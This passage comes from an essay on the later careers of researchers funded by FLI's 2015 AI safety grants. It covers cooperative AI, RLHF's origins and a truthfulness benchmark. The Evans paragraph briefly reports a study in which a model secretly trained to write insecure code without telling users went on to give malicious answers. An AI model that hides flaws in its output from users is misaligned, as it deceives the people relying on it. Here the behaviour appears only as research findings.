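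The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes Russell on the 2025 statement: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of causing extinction. The text he signed uses the word "prohibition". Zvi read it as a refusal to allow, under anything like present conditions, any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. The two readings are compatible if one thinks, as Russell does, that developers have to show their system is safe before they build it, because the requirement would in effect ban any developer who can't show that.

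### Conitzer: from moral judgments to cooperation

Conitzer is the strongest case for lasting recruitment. He had no known connection to AI risk before 2015, his FLI project was a new direction, and he was still working on its questions nine years later. In 2024 he published the book *Moral AI* with the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, his partner on the grant. The same year he was lead author of a paper, with Russell as a co-author, arguing that developers should use social choice theory when they train AI on the judgments of people who disagree. Conitzer had brought the same problem of combining conflicting rankings to his FLI project, and the paper applied it to chatbots.

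He moved from Duke to Carnegie Mellon, where he directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures, two funders concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, have supported the lab. Researchers in this area study how AI systems that act for different people can avoid harming one another. The subject is unusual in some ways because software can sometimes inspect other software.

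Suppose two programs play a game in which each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other program does, so two ordinary players both defect and get 1. But suppose each owner submits a program that reads the other's code and cooperates only if it is identical to its own. Two such programs will cooperate and get 3 each. An owner who swaps in a program that always defects will get 1 instead of 3, because the other program will detect the difference and defect too. Neither owner gains by switching, so the two programs cooperate without the owners having to trust each other.

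The trick is fragile, because two programs written for the same purpose would defect if their code differed by one comma. Making cooperation survive such differences is one of the research problems. It uses the same mathematics as the game theory of auctions and elections in 2015, but the problem is very different.

Conitzer signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, so there is little doubt about his beliefs. He also took later safety money, so he stayed in the field after FLI stopped paying. It is unclear how much of this is due to FLI. Its grant came at the right moment and paid for his turn to safety work, but the later funders might have found him anyway.

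### Ermon: a change that didn't clearly last

Ermon at first looks like an equally good recruit. In 2015 he proposed to make probabilistic inference more robust, which was close to his existing work. In 2018 he won a second grant, of $100,000, for "Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning". He had moved to a harder version of Russell's subject, in which several agents respond to one another and the machine has to infer each one's goals. He and his students published on it in 2019.

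He is now better known for diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise, and he co-founded a company, Inception, to build language models that way. His name is not among those the Center for AI Safety displays. This doesn't mean he stopped caring about safety, and a method he developed for imitating experts is still widely used. But most of his work since has gone into making AI more capable, a purpose FLI expressly excluded in its 2015 rules. He falls well short of Conitzer on the test of lasting change, despite having been paid twice.

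Percy Liang falls between the two. Open Philanthropy gave him about $1.3 million in 2017 for research on safe and reliable machine learning, so he too received safety philanthropy after FLI's grant. He later became director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, where he has worked on testing large AI models and getting their developers to disclose more. This work continues his 2015 interest in when a system can be relied on. He isn't among the displayed signers either.

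With Russell, Conitzer, Ermon and Liang, at least four of the 20 computer scientists took further money from funders concerned with AI safety.

### Three who kept to nearer dangers

Thomas Dietterich wrote an article with Horvitz in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2015, three months after the awards. They argued that runaway self-improvement contradicts what computer scientists know about the limits that computational complexity puts on learning and reasoning. Some problems take so many steps that no machine, however fast or clever, can solve every case exactly. Dietterich and Horvitz allowed that a system redesigning itself might still make significant jumps in ability.

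The complexity argument is weaker than it sounds, because complexity results usually concern the hardest cases, and a machine can do a lot of good or harm with answers that are only good enough. Horvitz signed the extinction statement eight years later. Dietterich is not among the displayed signatories, though his Oregon State colleague Prasad Tadepalli is. Dietterich used his FLI grant for safety research and kept his earlier view that ordinary failures matter more.

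Michael Wooldridge, whom FLI paid to work on a code of ethics for AI research, was also doubtful. In his 2020 book *The Road to Conscious Machines*, he treated the idea that a machine could suddenly surpass its makers as implausible and gave more weight to harms such as unemployment and autonomous weapons. Two of his Oxford colleagues, Edith Elkind and Philip Torr, signed in 2023, as did Conitzer, who also had a post at Oxford.

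Francesca Rossi left Padova for IBM, where she became global leader for AI ethics. She was president of AAAI when FLI published the pause letter. A week or two later she, Selman, Dietterich, Horvitz and other current and past AAAI presidents published their own letter. They listed errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs as their concerns, and called for more research and cooperation instead of a pause. Selman signed the extinction statement the following month, so he evidently saw no conflict between it and the AAAI presidents' letter.

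In March 2025 Rossi's presidential panel on the future of AI research published a report that included a survey of 475 people. About 70% opposed halting research on AGI until researchers could fully control such systems, while 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. Most respondents therefore accepted safety as a goal but rejected the remedy that Russell backed seven months later. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for AI researchers in general.

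If the 2015 program was meant to get computer scientists to work on safety regardless of their views on extinction, Dietterich counts as a success. Rossi and Wooldridge are less clear cases, since both had been concerned with ethics and policy, and it is hard to say what either would have done differently without FLI.

Manuela Veloso's position is less clear. On 30 June 2015, the day before FLI announced the awards, she and Russell sat on a panel about whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, called the discussion "spirited" but did not say who took which side. Veloso later led AI research at JPMorgan Chase.

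### The junior winners

Christiano, Steinhardt, Evans and Long Ouyang, who were students or hardly known in 2015, have arguably influenced AI more since then than most of the professors. Together they received $465,012, under 7% of the grant money.

Christiano's $50,000 project was about systems that act as a human operator would have wanted if the operator had been involved. In a summary published by the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might have to judge matters "too complex for them to reason about unaided". In 2017, at OpenAI, he led a paper on training a machine from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. The robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula, from about 900 choices that took less than an hour.

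Ouyang was the first author of the 2022 paper in which OpenAI applied this approach to a large language model. Christiano was a co-author. The model first learned from answers that people had written. It then produced several answers to each question, and people ranked them. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that matched the rankings. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers the first as

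1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

With scores of 2 and 1 the chance is 73%, and with scores of 4 and 1 it is 95%. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. People preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT later that year.

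This resembles what Ouyang proposed to FLI. He complained in 2015 that program-writing software was "truthful rather than helpful". Asked for a word starting with the letter a, it might return just "a", which meets the request but is useless. Seven years later, he and his colleagues were training a language model to do what users meant.

But Ouyang was not a known advocate on AI risk in 2015. His background was in the computational study of language and thought, and he presented his project under "validity", one of FLI's four headings. A skeptic could have said he was relabelling his existing research. The resemblance also doesn't show that the grant led him to OpenAI. The method came from Christiano and others, OpenAI had its own reasons to want a model that followed instructions, and many people worked on the paper. His name doesn't appear among the displayed signers of the extinction statement.

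The method also has a flaw that may limit how much safer it made AI. The reward model learns what people like, and people can like answers that are confident but wrong. Evans has studied this kind of problem. In 2021 he and two colleagues designed a test of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs. The best language model answered 58% of them truthfully, against 94% for people. In 2025 he and others trained a model only to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that it then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions. FLI gave Evans a second grant, $225,000 to study how to break hard questions into pieces that people can check, and he is the only junior winner it went on supporting. He still fits the reward account, because he was already working on the subject when he first applied.

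Steinhardt's case is the clearest reason not to credit the grants with recipients' later careers. All of his FLI money went to the summer program for high school students. He became a professor at Berkeley, and in 2016 he and Christiano wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Dario Amodei and three others. "Concrete Problems" was many machine learning researchers' introduction to the field. Steinhardt also helped supervise the doctorate of Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and organized the statement that seven of the computer scientists signed.
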